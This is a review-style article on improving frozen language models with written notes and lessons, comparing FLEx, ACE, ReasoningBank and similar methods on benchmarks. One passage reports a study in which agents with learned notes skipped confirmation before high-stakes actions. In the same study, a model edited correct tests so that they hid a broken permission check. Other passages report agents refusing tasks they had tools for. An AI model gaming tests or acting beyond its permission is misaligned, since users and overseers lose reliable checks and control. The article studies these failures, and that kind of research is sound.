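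Even on SNARKS and BOOLEAN, explanations from an unrelated benchmark kept a little under half of the gain. In one published response, Llama-8B's prompt contained six logical expressions, each followed by an explanation of why a sentence was sarcastic. The model ignored the sarcasm, worked through the new expression step by step, and got it right. The unrelated explanations contained nothing useful about logic, but they did demonstrate the format of explaining before answering.

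On the other four benchmarks, mismatched explanations were worse than none, and the published examples suggest two reasons. One is that models imitate the mismatch. Given an ECQA prompt with explanations from e-SNLI and asked how sanctions against a school affected the school's efforts to change, Llama-70B wrote about a woman checking her baggage at an airport and chose the wrong option. The other is that an explanation swapped in from the same benchmark can contradict the answer beside it. In one BOOLEAN prompt, three of the six explanations reach the opposite conclusion from the answer that follows, so the model can learn from the examples that its answer need not agree with its reasoning. This may be why swaps within ECQA, e-SNLI and Causal Judgment did more damage than explanations from another benchmark.

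A mismatched explanation can do harm of its own, so the drop in performance it causes is a poor measure of how much a good explanation helps. A neutral note that gives no advice about the task is a better control. Correction prefixes could cause the same harm, because their rules will not fit every question.

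## ACE: lessons that accumulate in the prompt over time

LEAP and FLEx write their advice once, so a rule that fits some questions badly stays in the prompt until somebody removes it. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduced ACE, which keeps changing its advice as the model works. After each task, the model reviews its attempt and adds lessons to notes that go into the prompt for the next task.

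ACE's notes are much longer than a correction prefix. In one test they added about 13,600 tokens to each model call, while the average FLEx prefix has 162. The notes include strategies that worked and facts about the subject, as well as common mistakes.

### Three roles and single-entry edits

ACE divides the work into three roles. The generator attempts the task with the current notes in its prompt and marks which entries helped and which misled it. The reflector reads the attempt, along with any feedback on it, and extracts lessons, which it can refine over up to five rounds. The curator turns the lessons into new entries. An ordinary program adds these to the notes, so no model changes the entries already there. In the main experiments, DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weights model, played all three roles, so the gains can't come from a stronger teacher, as they could in RICP.

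Each entry has an identifier, a short piece of advice or information, and two counters for how often the generator marked it helpful or harmful. The program updates the counters and removes near-duplicate entries. When the notes exceed a set length, ACE also merges or deletes old and little-used entries, much as TRAN prunes its rules.

A developer can use ACE offline or online. Offline, the model works through a set of training tasks up to five times, then keeps its notes fixed during the test. Online, the model updates its notes after each test task, as in TRAN.

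### How one rewrite erased the notes

*Dynamic Cheatsheet* (2025), which inspired ACE, also keeps notes from one task to the next but has no separate reflector. In the version that Zhang and colleagues tested, the model rewrites all the notes after every task. They ran it on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent (a model that acts in steps and uses tools) writes code to operate simulated apps for email, payments and music. After 60 steps, the notes had 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model rewrote them in 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had reached with no notes.

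Zhang and colleagues call this context collapse. More than 99% of the text disappeared in one step, and the agent lost 9.6 points, over three times what the notes had gained. The percentages fit AppWorld's ordinary test of 168 tasks, where they would mean the agent solved 112 tasks before the collapse, 96 after it and 107 with no notes. The shortfall of 11 tasks against no notes could therefore be partly chance. A text of 122 tokens can be useful, since many FLEx prefixes are about that long. The harm came from losing the details in the old notes. The length of those notes contributed indirectly, because a model rewriting a long text tends to shorten it.

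This was a single case, but Zhang and colleagues also ran ACE with and without single-entry edits, which leave the other entries unchanged. On the ordinary AppWorld test, the average score was 53.3% with no notes, 56.9% with ACE without these edits, and 70.3% with the full method. The edits accounted for nearly four fifths of the gain.

*GEPA* (2025) searches for a better prompt. A model reflects on its attempts, proposes and tests changes to the prompt, and combines lessons from prompts that do well on different tasks. Zhang and colleagues make a related criticism of methods like this, arguing that they favour short, general instructions and drop details that matter. They call this brevity bias. LEAP's high-level principles had the same weakness. However, an optimised AppWorld prompt printed in the ACE paper, apparently GEPA's, is too specific in places. It includes sound advice on splitting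 a bill, such as dividing by the number of roommates plus one, but also an instruction to label the payment requests "I paid for cable bill."

### What ACE gained

The next table gives average percentages on AppWorld and two financial benchmarks. In FiNER, the model labels items in company reports with one of 139 types, and in Formula it does financial calculations. The AppWorld figure averages four scores, because single tasks and whole groups of related tasks are each scored on an ordinary and a harder test. "Answers" shows whether the method could use the correct answers while building its notes or prompt.

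| Method | Answers | AppWorld | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added notes | – | 42.4 | 69.1 |
| Solved examples in the prompt | yes | 46.0 | 69.6 |
| GEPA | yes | 46.4 | 72.5 |
| ACE, offline | yes | 59.4 | 81.9 |
| ACE, offline | no | 57.2 | 77.1 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet, online | no | 51.9 | 65.4 |
| ACE, online | no | 56.1 | 72.9 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet, online | yes | not tested | 71.8 |
| ACE, online | yes | not tested | 76.6 |

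ACE scores 59.5% online in the paper's main AppWorld table, but for that result it started with notes it had already built offline, while Dynamic Cheatsheet started without such notes. When ACE also starts without them, its lead over Dynamic Cheatsheet shrinks from 7.6 to 4.2 points, and Dynamic Cheatsheet completes more whole groups of tasks on the ordinary test (58.9% against 51.8%).

The gains carry over to other models and subjects, but their size varies. ACE raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 from 73.3% to 82.8% on the financial benchmarks, but raised Llama-3.3-70B's score on FiNER only from 62.5% to 64.9%. On a medical diagnosis benchmark, DeepSeek-V3.1's score rose from 75.2% to 90.2% with ACE but only to 76.4% with GEPA. The two methods scored about the same at writing database queries, with 52.9% for ACE and 52.2% for GEPA.

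Long notes make each task more expensive. On AppWorld, ACE raised the input from about 172,000 to 366,000 tokens per task. Much of this text is the same in every call, so a provider can store it in processed form and charge less for it. In a test with GPT-5.1, this caching reduced the input bill by 82.6%. Zhang and colleagues report that building the notes took 39 million input tokens, compared with 204 million for GEPA's prompt. But ACE's figure covers only one pass through the training tasks, and the five passes allowed in the main experiments could bring its total close to GEPA's.

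### What feedback ACE needs

ACE did nearly as well without correct answers on AppWorld because the agent's code either runs or produces an error, and the reflector can learn from that result. On FiNER, the model can't tell from its own work that it picked the wrong label out of 139. Offline ACE raised the FiNER score from 70.7% to 78.3% with correct answers, but only to 71.1% without them, and online ACE without them lowered it to 67.3%. This fits the results for self-refinement, where models rarely found their own mistakes without outside information.

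Occasional bad lessons do less damage than a lack of feedback. When Zhang and colleagues told the reflector to produce harmful advice at every fifth step, FiNER accuracy was still 76.1%. Accuracy fell below the baseline, to 66.7%, only when the reflector produced harmful advice at every step.

### Do the notes need to be long?

Zhang and colleagues argue that language models, unlike people, work better with long and detailed notes because they can pick out what is relevant. Their experiments only partially support this. FiNER accuracy barely changed when they limited the notes to 10,000, 50,000 or 100,000 tokens (78.6%, 78.4% and 78.3%). They also accept that some tasks need only brief advice, such as HotpotQA, one of the benchmarks in the LEAP study.

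*Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a later method that lets an agent decide how to build the notes for each task. The notes ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens, and the method did better than earlier ones while using fewer tokens. The right length seems to depend on how many separate facts a task requires. FiNER requires telling 139 labels apart, whereas a handful of rules covers most of CounterBench. That may be why condensing helped FLEx and hurt ACE.

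### Tasks that agents could solve before

Single-entry edits protect old notes from deletion, but new notes can still make the agent worse at tasks it already handled well. In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for such losses in agents built on a frozen GPT-5.4. They combined four improvement methods, including GEPA but not ACE, with two agent programs and two benchmarks to produce 16 improved agents. One benchmark has 97 banking tasks and the other has 89 command-line tasks. Each agent attempted every task eight times, and a task counted as covered if at least one attempt succeeded.

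All 16 agents gained some tasks and lost others. Together they gained 106 and lost 79. One banking agent raised its average success rate from 27.4% to 32.6% while gaining 13 tasks and losing 10. GEPA's four agents gained 22 tasks and lost 22.

Some of these losses would occur even if the agent had not changed. An agent that solves a task 10% of the time has a 57% chance (1 − 0.9⁸) of at least one success in eight attempts and a 43% chance of none. In two identical rounds of eight attempts, it would "lose" such a task about a quarter of the time (0.57 × 0.43) and "gain" it equally often. The counts of gained and lost tasks therefore overstate the effect of the changes in both directions.

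There is better evidence that changes can interfere with each other. Wang and colleagues took two groups of related changes from each of eight improved agents and tested each group alone. In two cases, a group did better alone than with the agent's other changes, though by at most 1.8 points. They also tested generic reminders, such as to check the tools and verify the result, which raised the success rate by 0.4 points in one of four settings, left it unchanged in another, and lowered it by 1.7 and 4.2 points in the other two. Specific changes beat the matching reminder in 15 of 16 comparisons, which supports the ACE paper's case against generic advice. But the improved agents also had changes to their code and settings, so the study can't show how many tasks an agent would lose from notes alone.

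In *SelfImprove-Bench*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested ACE and two methods that can also change an agent's code. The agents played six games and revised their notes or code after each round. They sometimes replayed an earlier round, and the researchers compared the new score with the original. Scores fell in 8 of 18 combinations of method and game. ACE scored lower on the replay in four of the six games, even though it had already taken notes on those rounds.

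Yet on new rounds of the same difficulty, ACE's final notes improved the score in all six games. In a game similar to Minesweeper, the replay score fell from 0.239 to 0.193, while the score on new rounds rose from 0.134 to 0.316. The new-round comparison starts from an agent that has learned nothing, whereas in the replay comparison the agent may already have notes from earlier rounds when it first plays a round. The lower replay scores therefore mean that later notes sometimes did slight harm, not that the agent would have done better without notes. ACE's replay scores fell by between 0.011 and 0.085, so some of the falls may be due to chance.

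Length is an unlikely cause here, because ACE ended with only 25 to 46 separate pieces of advice per game. The content is a more plausible explanation. ACE revised only 14% of its recorded advice, compared with 31% and 40% for the other two methods, which generally ended with better scores. Xu and colleagues suggest that frequent revision may help. A comparison of three methods that differ in many other ways can't establish this, but it points to a drawback of ACE's design, which protects mistaken entries from rewriting as much as good ones.

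### Notes that claim too much

A note that is correct for the task that produced it can also be harmful in the next. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on routine coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user replied that it didn't need to keep asking. The agent finished the job and wrote a note for future sessions. The researchers then put that note into new sessions with different tasks, where the agent could find a reason to check before acting if it looked around. In one, the agent had to send a $1.2 million payment run, and the account was unverified. A model rated the stakes on a ten-point scale, with a median of 2 for the chores and 9 for the new tasks.

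Without notes, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted without checking in less than 1% of runs. With notes, Sonnet did so in 66 to 81% of runs and Opus in 35 to 58%, depending on the type of task. The notes came only from coding tasks, but they affected everyday tasks about as much as coding tasks.

Liang and colleagues explain the mechanism with a minimal example. Suppose that acting without asking is right in one context, c₀, and harmful in every other. If the note records both the permission and c₀, an agent that follows it exactly does no harm. If the note leaves out c₀, the agent acts without asking everywhere, and its rate of harmful actions becomes

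P(x ≠ c₀),

the share of tasks x that fall outside the original context. Most notes did leave it out. One read "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions," with deletions as an example. A model rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than what the user had said.

Better-worded notes would solve only part of the problem. When the researchers supplied the full transcript of the chore instead of a note, the two models still acted without checking in 10 to 60% of runs. A transcript keeps the original context, so in these cases the models themselves applied the permission too widely. Broader notes also did not consistently cause more harm.

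Another experiment is closer to ACE because the notes record a way of working rather than a user's wishes. The agents first repaired outdated software tests, where changing the test was correct. A typical lesson was "solution.py is frozen; when a test disagrees, update the test." The agents then faced 50 cases in which the test was right and the program had a broken safeguard, such as a permission check that gave an unknown user administrator rights. After ten repair sessions, in 82% of runs with its notes, Claude Sonnet 5 altered the test so that it no longer caught the fault, compared with 3% of runs without notes and 1% with transcripts.

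This failure comes from the notes' content rather than their length or age, since a single repair session was enough for Sonnet 5 to hide the fault in 54% of runs. ACE's counters might not catch such an entry, because the generator would mark it helpful after every routine repair and the harm would appear only in the rare case where the test was right. Most of the models in the study are Claude models, and the researchers designed the high-stakes tasks to bring out the problem, so the rates are weak evidence of how often it happens in ordinary use.

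### Notes that are out of date

A note can also become wrong because the world changes. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Stay Still*, built a simulated online shop and changed it in three steps. They added a new capability with its tools, then added shortcuts to information that had taken several steps to find, then removed some tools. Five models served simulated customers in each version, with either no notes, raw records of work in earlier versions, or summaries of that work. The table gives the average percentage of steps in the customers' requests that each model completed.

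| Model | No notes | Raw records | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60.9 | 60.6 | 58.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 48.5 | 49.5 | 45.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 50.0 | 53.9 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 51.1 | 47.6 | 45.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.9 | 42.6 | 44.6 |

Summaries lowered the score for four of the five models and raised it for DeepSeek. Li and colleagues examined Claude Opus 4.5's failures and found that, with summaries, it more often told customers it couldn't do something when it had a tool for the job. Raw records did not have this effect. They conclude that the model relied on an outdated idea of which tools existed and did not check the current list. If they are right, both age and content were at fault, since the information was old and the summary had turned a past observation into a general statement.

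The scores for the first version of the shop cast doubt on this account. According to the paper, the records and summaries come only from earlier versions, so there should be none for the first. Yet on that version, Qwen3's score fell from 58.8% to 41.1% with summaries, and DeepSeek's rose from 52.9% to 68.1% with raw records. Either the models received some other text, or scores vary between runs by more than most of the differences in the table. The increase in missed tools was also particularly clear in the first two versions, before any tools had been removed. Removing tools is the most direct test of outdated notes, and in that test summaries lowered the score for three models and raised it for two.

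Agents may be especially likely to follow bad advice. *The Compliance Trap* (2026) reports that, in a set of website tasks, agents adopted advice that conflicted with the task more often than helpful advice, by 25 to 41 percentage points. This does not mean that they prefer bad advice, because conflicting advice always recommends something new, while helpful advice often recommends what the model would have done anyway, so following it changes nothing.

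Unlike an overly broad note, an outdated one may have been accurate when the agent wrote it, so checking new entries more carefully would not prevent the problem. The agent has to replace the note once it is outdated. *PAST-Bench* (2026) tests this ability, among others, by running agents through 204 tasks with and without their retained experience. A modified agent called Hermes+ gained more from its experience on average, and improved most on tasks that required replacing outdated information.

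## Agents that learn only from failed attempts

ACE learns from successes as well as failures, and on tasks where the agent can't see its own mistakes, it gained little without the correct answers. In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents write lessons only from failed attempts, without telling them the right answer or even that they had failed. With these lessons, the agents solved some of the tasks they had failed before, but they rarely got better at new ones.

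### How the agents collect lessons

An agent works in a loop. The model writes an action as text, such as "go to drawer 1". A program carries out the action and adds the result to the prompt, and then the model writes the next action. The record of actions and results is called a trajectory.

Let xₜ be the task at step t, τₜ the agent's trajectory on it, and Sₜ the stored lessons afterwards. The agent attempts xₜ with the lessons Sₜ₋₁ in its prompt, and yₜ is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The update rule is

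Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ if yₜ = 1,

Sₜ = U(Sₜ₋₁, τₜ) if yₜ = 0.

The updater, U, uses the same frozen model to revise the lessons. S₀ is empty. A controlling program checks yₜ to decide whether to call the updater, but doesn't pass the result on. The updater's input therefore doesn't state that every trajectory it receives is a failure, although it can include ordinary error messages from the task.

To make failures common, Zhao and colleagues gave each model its own stream of tasks, all of which it had failed in three trial runs without lessons. They tested three existing systems for storing and revising lessons:

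- *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) keeps separate notes, each with a title, a one-sentence description and some advice. For every new task, a search retrieves the notes from the most similar past tasks.
- *SkillOpt* (2026) keeps a single document of instructions, called a skill, and proposes edits after each batch of tasks. It adopts the edited version only if that version scores higher on a separate set of validation tasks.
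- *Evo-Harness* (2026) draws a candidate lesson from each failed attempt. After each batch, it sorts the lessons into procedures for particular types of task and general strategies for all of them, and it selects the relevant ones before each new attempt.

SkillOpt has an advantage over the other two because it uses validation scores to choose which edits to keep, although the updater never receives those scores. In its usual setting, where it also learns from successes, SkillOpt raised GPT-5.5's scores on five benchmarks by 5 to 57.5 percentage points when the model ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

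Zhao and colleagues used ten models, from a Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion weights to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but they did not use every model with every system. The tasks came from four environments.

| Environment | What the agent does | Held-out tasks | Steps allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Finds and uses objects in a house described in text | 134 | 30 |
| τ²-Bench-Verified | Helps a simulated airline, shop or phone customer | 100 | 200 |
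| WebArena-Verified | Finds information or makes changes on four websites | 165 | 30 |
| WebShop | Buys a product that fits a description | 80 | 20 |

### Old tasks and new tasks

After each update, the agent used the new lessons to retry the failed tasks that the update was based on, once each. Source-task recovery is the share of these tasks that it solved on the retry. Zhao and colleagues also froze the lessons at intervals and tested the agent on the held-out tasks.

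On WebArena-Verified, agents with ReasoningBank recovered between 3.5% and 15.4% of their failed tasks, but most of these agents ended at or below their initial held-out score. On WebShop, where a purchase earns partial credit, the average score on retried tasks was between 2.5% and 11.8%. The table gives held-out scores for the cases that Zhao and colleagues highlight.

| Tasks | System | Model | Before | After |
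|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, Reddit | ReasoningBank | Qwen3.5-4B | 25.9 | 7.4 |
| WebArena, Reddit | ReasoningBank | Qwen3.5-35B | 55.6 | 48.1 |
| WebArena, shop administration | ReasoningBank | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 47.8 | 47.8 |
| WebShop | Evo-Harness | GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.1 | 23.8 |
| WebShop | SkillOpt | GLM-5.1 | 27.4 | 27.7 |
| WebShop | SkillOpt | Qwen3.5-27B | 21.6 | 32.2 |

Any single row of results is weak evidence because the Reddit test has only 27 tasks. Qwen3.5-35B lost two tasks and Qwen3.5-4B lost five. The evidence for a general problem is how often the pattern recurs across models, systems and environments, including ALFWorld and τ²-Bench-Verified. More experience didn't help when Zhao and colleagues extended the ALFWorld stream to 800 tasks for three models. Qwen3.5-27B's held-out score with Evo-Harness fell further, and Qwen3.5-4B's with SkillOpt levelled off.

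The recovery figures probably overstate the lessons' effect, because an agent sometimes solves a task on another try without any lesson. An agent with a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt will fail four times in a row 66% of the time (0.9⁴), and its chance on the fifth attempt is still 10%. Across many such tasks, the agent would show 10% recovery without lessons, which is well within the range on WebArena-Verified. *VRL-Bench* (2026) made the missing comparison with plain retrying on other computer tasks, giving agents up to six attempts at each. None of three methods that write notes after a failure beat plain retrying in all six settings, although an adapted version of ACE beat it in five.

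The held-out test may understate the lessons' value for a different reason. The lessons come from tasks that the model failed four times, while the held-out tasks are an ordinary mix that includes many it already solves. Advice about the hardest tasks would therefore seldom help in the test and could often distract the model. *Sentry* (2026) reports this effect in ACE's notes about failures, which on average did more harm when the failure was absent than good when it occurred. The same notes worked better when the agent saw them only after the failure had appeared. ReasoningBank and Evo-Harness already try to show only relevant lessons, so this effect is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Testing the agents on new tasks as hard as those the lessons came from would show how much it matters.

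### Four kinds of bad lesson

Three paid annotators compared failed trajectories with the lessons that came out of them, and Zhao and colleagues sorted the errors into four kinds.

In the first, the lesson recommends something that contributed to the failure. An ALFWorld agent had to look at a statue under a desk lamp. It spent 20 of its 30 steps opening ten drawers, then found the statue on the first shelf, left it there and ran out of steps. The new lesson included the claim that "the agent successfully located the target statue" and advice to search every container of one type before trying another.

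In the second, the agent misidentified the cause of its failure. It had to open the "Cabinets, Racks & Shelves" page of an online shop, which is under office products. It stopped at "Racks, Shelves & Drawers", under home and kitchen, and reported success. In its note, it recommended using the page's filters and navigation links to confirm the category. It had already done that, and the page had correctly shown which category it was in. The useful lesson would have been to compare that category's name with the one it was asked to find.

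In the third kind, the updater leaves out a condition when it stores the lesson. On WebShop, an agent must click "Back to Search" before it starts a new search from a results page. The updater identified this condition, but the rule it stored required the agent to always click "Back to Search" on a results page. An agent that followed this rule would never open a product. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) found that broad, underspecified lessons do more harm than specific ones, and that narrowing a harmful lesson's scope can preserve its benefit.

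The fourth kind of lesson is a direct instruction that leads to further failures. After one failed phone-support task, an agent wrote that it should stop troubleshooting and transfer the customer to a human if three explanations hadn't worked. In a later task, a customer asked which buttons to press. The agent was about to explain, but then cited the rule and transferred the customer with several possible repairs untried. In another, the agent told the customer to look for a menu item called "run_speed_test", which is the name of an internal tool, and then treated the customer's confusion as grounds for a transfer. Both tasks failed, though Zhao and colleagues note that they didn't rerun them without the rule.

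The next table shows how often each kind of error appeared, as a percentage of the updates the annotators reviewed. The figures are averages over two environments for ReasoningBank and three for the other systems. One update can have several errors.

| Error | ReasoningBank, Qwen3.5-27B | SkillOpt, Qwen3.5-27B | Evo-Harness, Qwen3.5-27B | Evo-Harness, GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure taken for success | 38 | 42 | 29 | 24 |
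| Wrong cause | 50 | 40 | 38 | 32 |
| Lost or distorted condition | 31 | 29 | 30 | 24 |
| Harmful instruction | 39 | 40 | 35 | 25 |

With the same system, GPT-5.6 Sol made fewer errors of every kind than Qwen3.5-27B but still named a wrong cause in almost a third of its updates. Some of these errors follow from the experiment's design, because an updater that isn't told the attempt failed can easily praise it. Assigning errors to categories also requires judgement, and Zhao and colleagues don't report how often the annotators agreed.

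### Correct lessons that did not help

To test whether bad diagnosis was the only problem, Zhao and colleagues kept only the lessons that people had checked and found correct, then retested the agents on the old and held-out tasks. They tested Qwen3.5-27B with ReasoningBank in two environments and GPT-5.6 Sol with Evo-Harness in three.

Source-task recovery rose modestly in all five set-ups, but in four of them the final held-out score was no higher than the score without any lessons. This is the paper's most informative result, because it shows that an accurate account of a failure can still be useless for the next task. The held-out sets have only 80 to 134 tasks, and with 100 tasks and a success rate of 50%, the margin of error is about 10 points. So the test can't rule out a gain of a few points, but it gives no sign of a large one.

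According to Zhao and colleagues, the correct lessons were too closely tied to the steps and conditions of the original task. The LEAP study gave the same reason for Gemini Pro's losses. Alternatively, the agents may not have followed the lessons. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* altered the stored experience of agents to see whether their behaviour changed. The agents depended consistently on raw records of past attempts but often disregarded or misread condensed versions. The hand-checking test can't distinguish lessons that are too narrow from lessons that an agent ignores, although the two problems need different fixes. Narrow lessons need rewriting, while ignored lessons need a different place in the prompt or a different model.

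### What feedback and successes added

Zhao and colleagues then relaxed the conditions one at a time for Qwen3.5-27B. First they showed the agent and the updater the official verdict on each failed attempt, including the score and any details the environment provides. On τ²-Bench-Verified, these details include actions the agent should have taken, down to the exact address it should have entered. Held-out scores were slightly higher than when the agent learned from failures without this feedback.

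In another version, an agent that failed could spend 10 more turns on the task to find out what had gone wrong. If it solved the task during those turns, the updater could learn from the solution. This also brought limited gains, and 20 turns worked only slightly better than 5.

Learning from successes alone, without any official verdict, helped much more. It produced the highest final held-out score on all four WebArena sites and, with SkillOpt, on WebShop. A mixture of successes and failures generally came second. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a failure shows what went wrong, while a success also shows how to combine useful actions into a complete procedure. In the statue task, for example, a record of a success shows that the agent has to pick up the statue and switch on the lamp, which a record of the failed search doesn't show.

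However, the successes and failures came from different tasks. The successes came from tasks that the model had solved in all three trial runs, and the failures from tasks it had failed in all three. Lessons from the easier tasks may simply apply to more of the held-out tasks. A fairer test would use tasks that the model solves about half the time, and compare lessons from successful attempts with lessons from failed attempts at the same task.

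Two studies from November 2026 found more value in failures. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, ran an agent on 38 to 54 training tasks from each of five benchmarks and told the lesson writer which attempts had succeeded. On Minecraft crafting and simulated science experiments, lessons from only the failed attempts beat lessons from only the successful ones, and using both worked best. The failure lessons also caused the agent to fail more tasks that it could already solve.

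*Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on finding and using the right tools for requests with several parts. Its accuracy was 68.1% without lessons, 71.0% with lessons from failures, 72.2% with lessons from successes and 73.2% with both. All three gains over no lessons were statistically significant, but the differences between the kinds of lesson were not. Failure lessons helped more with finding the right tools, and success lessons helped more with reducing wasted steps. One request was for a fact about the number 42, links on diversity and an example of the word "excellent" in use. Without lessons, the agent made one broad search, found only a dictionary and invented the links. With both kinds of lesson, it searched for each part separately and found tools for all three.

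The lesson writer in this experiment never saw the right answers, but wrong tool calls returned error messages, so the trajectory showed where something had failed. A failure could also be a single step in a successful attempt. Zhao and colleagues' result seems to apply to tasks that a model fails repeatedly and whose outcome it can't see, rather than to failures in general.

The evidence for successes isn't uniformly strong either. In the original ReasoningBank study, Ouyang and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 187 shopping tasks. It solved 39.0% without notes, 46.5% with notes from successes and 49.7% with notes from both successes and failures, so including failures let it solve six more tasks. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) ran ReasoningBank three times with GPT-5-mini on 187 WebArena shopping tasks. The best and worst of these identical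 runs also differed by six tasks.

Ye and colleagues gave ReasoningBank the true outcome of every attempt and let it learn from both successes and failures. On the full WebArena benchmark, it gained 1.5 points with tasks in their default order, which tends to put easy ones first, but lost 4.5 points with tasks in random order. Some methods recommended in its notes weren't available, such as sending commands directly to a website when the agent could only use a browser. Detailed grading criteria, feedback from the environment and a clearer description of what the agent could do recovered 31% of the loss.

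### Why FLEx gained from failures

FLEx also starts from mistakes alone, yet it raised held-out accuracy in all 33 of its tests. Avsian and colleagues worked under much easier conditions. Their annotators knew each answer was wrong and what the correct one was. They had to find the mistake in a single written response, whereas a τ²-Bench trajectory can have 200 steps. The model had also failed each question only once, so the errors may have been easier to correct than those in Zhao and colleagues' streams.

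FLEx keeps an explanation only if the model corrects its answer after reading it. This is a source-task recovery test, and the experiments with agents show that passing such a test can guarantee little about new tasks. FLEx adds a stage that condenses several explanations into general rules and chooses among 50 versions. When GPT-4o mini wrote the explanations and nobody checked them, average accuracy fell below the baseline on all three benchmarks, which resembles the agents' results.

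Access to the right answer can't account for the whole difference, because the agent improved only a little in the feedback version of τ²-Bench-Verified, where the updater saw the expected actions. The rest of the difference could come from human diagnosis, from the condensing and selection, or from the simpler tasks. Having people explain the agents' failures, with everything else unchanged, would show how much human diagnosis contributes.

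### Agents that improved at games

Some agents do get much better by using material they write themselves. In *Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026), frozen models played chess, Go on a 5 × 5 board, Hex (where players try to connect opposite sides of a board) and the dungeon game NetHack. After each round of training games, the model revised a collection of notes, strategies and Python programs that it could use in later games. The table shows scores in held-out board games, where a win counts as 100 and a draw as 50. The later chess scores are averages over the last five checkpoints, and the chess opponents come from the study's harder setting.

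| Game | Model | Before learning | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Claude Fable 5 | 37.5 | 73.3 |
| Chess | Claude Opus 5 | 25.0 | 66.4 |
| Chess | GPT-5.6 Sol | about 0 | 36.9 |
| Go | Claude Fable 5 | 20 | 80 |
| Hex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 40 | 77.5 |

The starting scores in chess come from only 12 games, but gains this large are unlikely to be due to chance. But not every model improved. Several stayed near their initial chess score, and Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 40% to between 10% and 25% in Go. In NetHack, Claude Opus 5.5 roughly tripled its average score, while GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from about 570 to 420.

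Singh and colleagues define plasticity as the held-out gain per unit of learning cost,

P = (S_T − S₀) / C_T,

where S₀ and S_T are the scores before learning and at checkpoint T, and C_T is the money spent on training games and revisions. Their main version of the measure stops counting where a fitted curve levels off. Averaged over the three board games, GPT-5.6 Sol gained 298 points per $1,000 and Claude Fable 5 gained 57, although Fable reached the higher score.

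GPT-5.6 Sol is also the model whose WebShop score fell with Evo-Harness, so the contrast between the two studies can't be due only to stronger models. The players learned from wins as well as losses. In chess, they also received a strong engine's rating of every move, so they had little need to work out where a game went wrong. Their held-out games were also closer to the training games, with the same rules and similar opponents. Gains against stronger opponents were generally smaller.

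The programs may matter even more than the feedback. Claude Fable 5 wrote its own chess engine to search ahead for good moves, and fixed it after particular losses. For instance, after failing to win from winning positions, it changed how the engine handled repeated positions, which can lead to a draw. A program like this runs the same way in every game, whereas a written rule helps only if the model follows it. In one GPT-5.5 run, the notes repeatedly included an instruction to load the saved move-picking program immediately, but the agent still spent its first steps listing and reading files.

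Models that improved little often didn't use the saved material. GPT-5.6 Luna barely improved, and it used none of the material in about 98% of the chess moves where some of it was relevant. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 failed to use it in only 2% to 6% of such moves. But Opus 4.8 improved much less than the other three, so regular use of the material didn't guarantee a large improvement.

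Singh and colleagues did not separate what the agents learned by playing from what they gained through extra computation. A model might write a good chess engine without having lost a game. Measuring how much the losses contributed would require a control such as the matched no-evidence search in *Agent Self-Improvement with Frozen Weights* (2026), where the writer never sees the attempts.

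## Whether notes need to be based on mistakes at all

An agent may improve with notes written from its mistakes even if the mistakes contributed little. The writer of the notes usually tries many versions and keeps those that score well, and this selection alone can raise the score. The notes may also repeat rules the writer already knew, or help only because they add text to the prompt. In *Agent Self-Improvement with Frozen Weights* (November 2026), Mitra and Saluja tried to separate these causes with two controls: a matched no-evidence search, whose writer never sees the agent's attempts, and a neutral note that contains no advice.

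### The agent, the teacher and the controls

The agent was Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion weights, run with its reasoning mode switched off. A larger Qwen model, the teacher, read the agent's failures on customer-service decisions and wrote short lessons of the form "when this happens, do that". After each change to the lessons, a program measured the agent's accuracy on a validation set and kept or reverted the change. Mitra and Saluja ran this procedure 12 times for each of three tasks, so their results do not depend on a single lucky or unlucky set of lessons.

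The no-evidence search kept the same teacher, instructions, budget limits and selection, but replaced the records of the agent's attempts with a fixed sentence. This control kept the teacher from reading the agent's mistakes. The teacher still had a description of the task and feedback on how its notes scored, and those scores carry some information about the mistakes.

The researchers also pre-registered the study. Before opening the data, they recorded the main comparisons, the statistical methods and the thresholds for success in a log designed to reveal later changes. They also committed to treating a gain of 5 percentage points as worthwhile. Pre-registration stops researchers from running many comparisons and presenting the most favourable as the one they had planned.

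### How much the mistakes added

The main test had 2,997 generated conversations between a shop and its customers. Each conversation stops where the agent must decide what to do, such as whether to change an address or ask a question first, and a program compares the decision with a fixed answer. The agent got 70.3% right with no lessons, 76.8% with notes from the no-evidence search and 80.9% with lessons from its mistakes.

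If B, N and L stand for these three scores, the total gain splits into two parts:

L − B = (N − B) + (L − N)

10.5 = 6.5 + 4.0.

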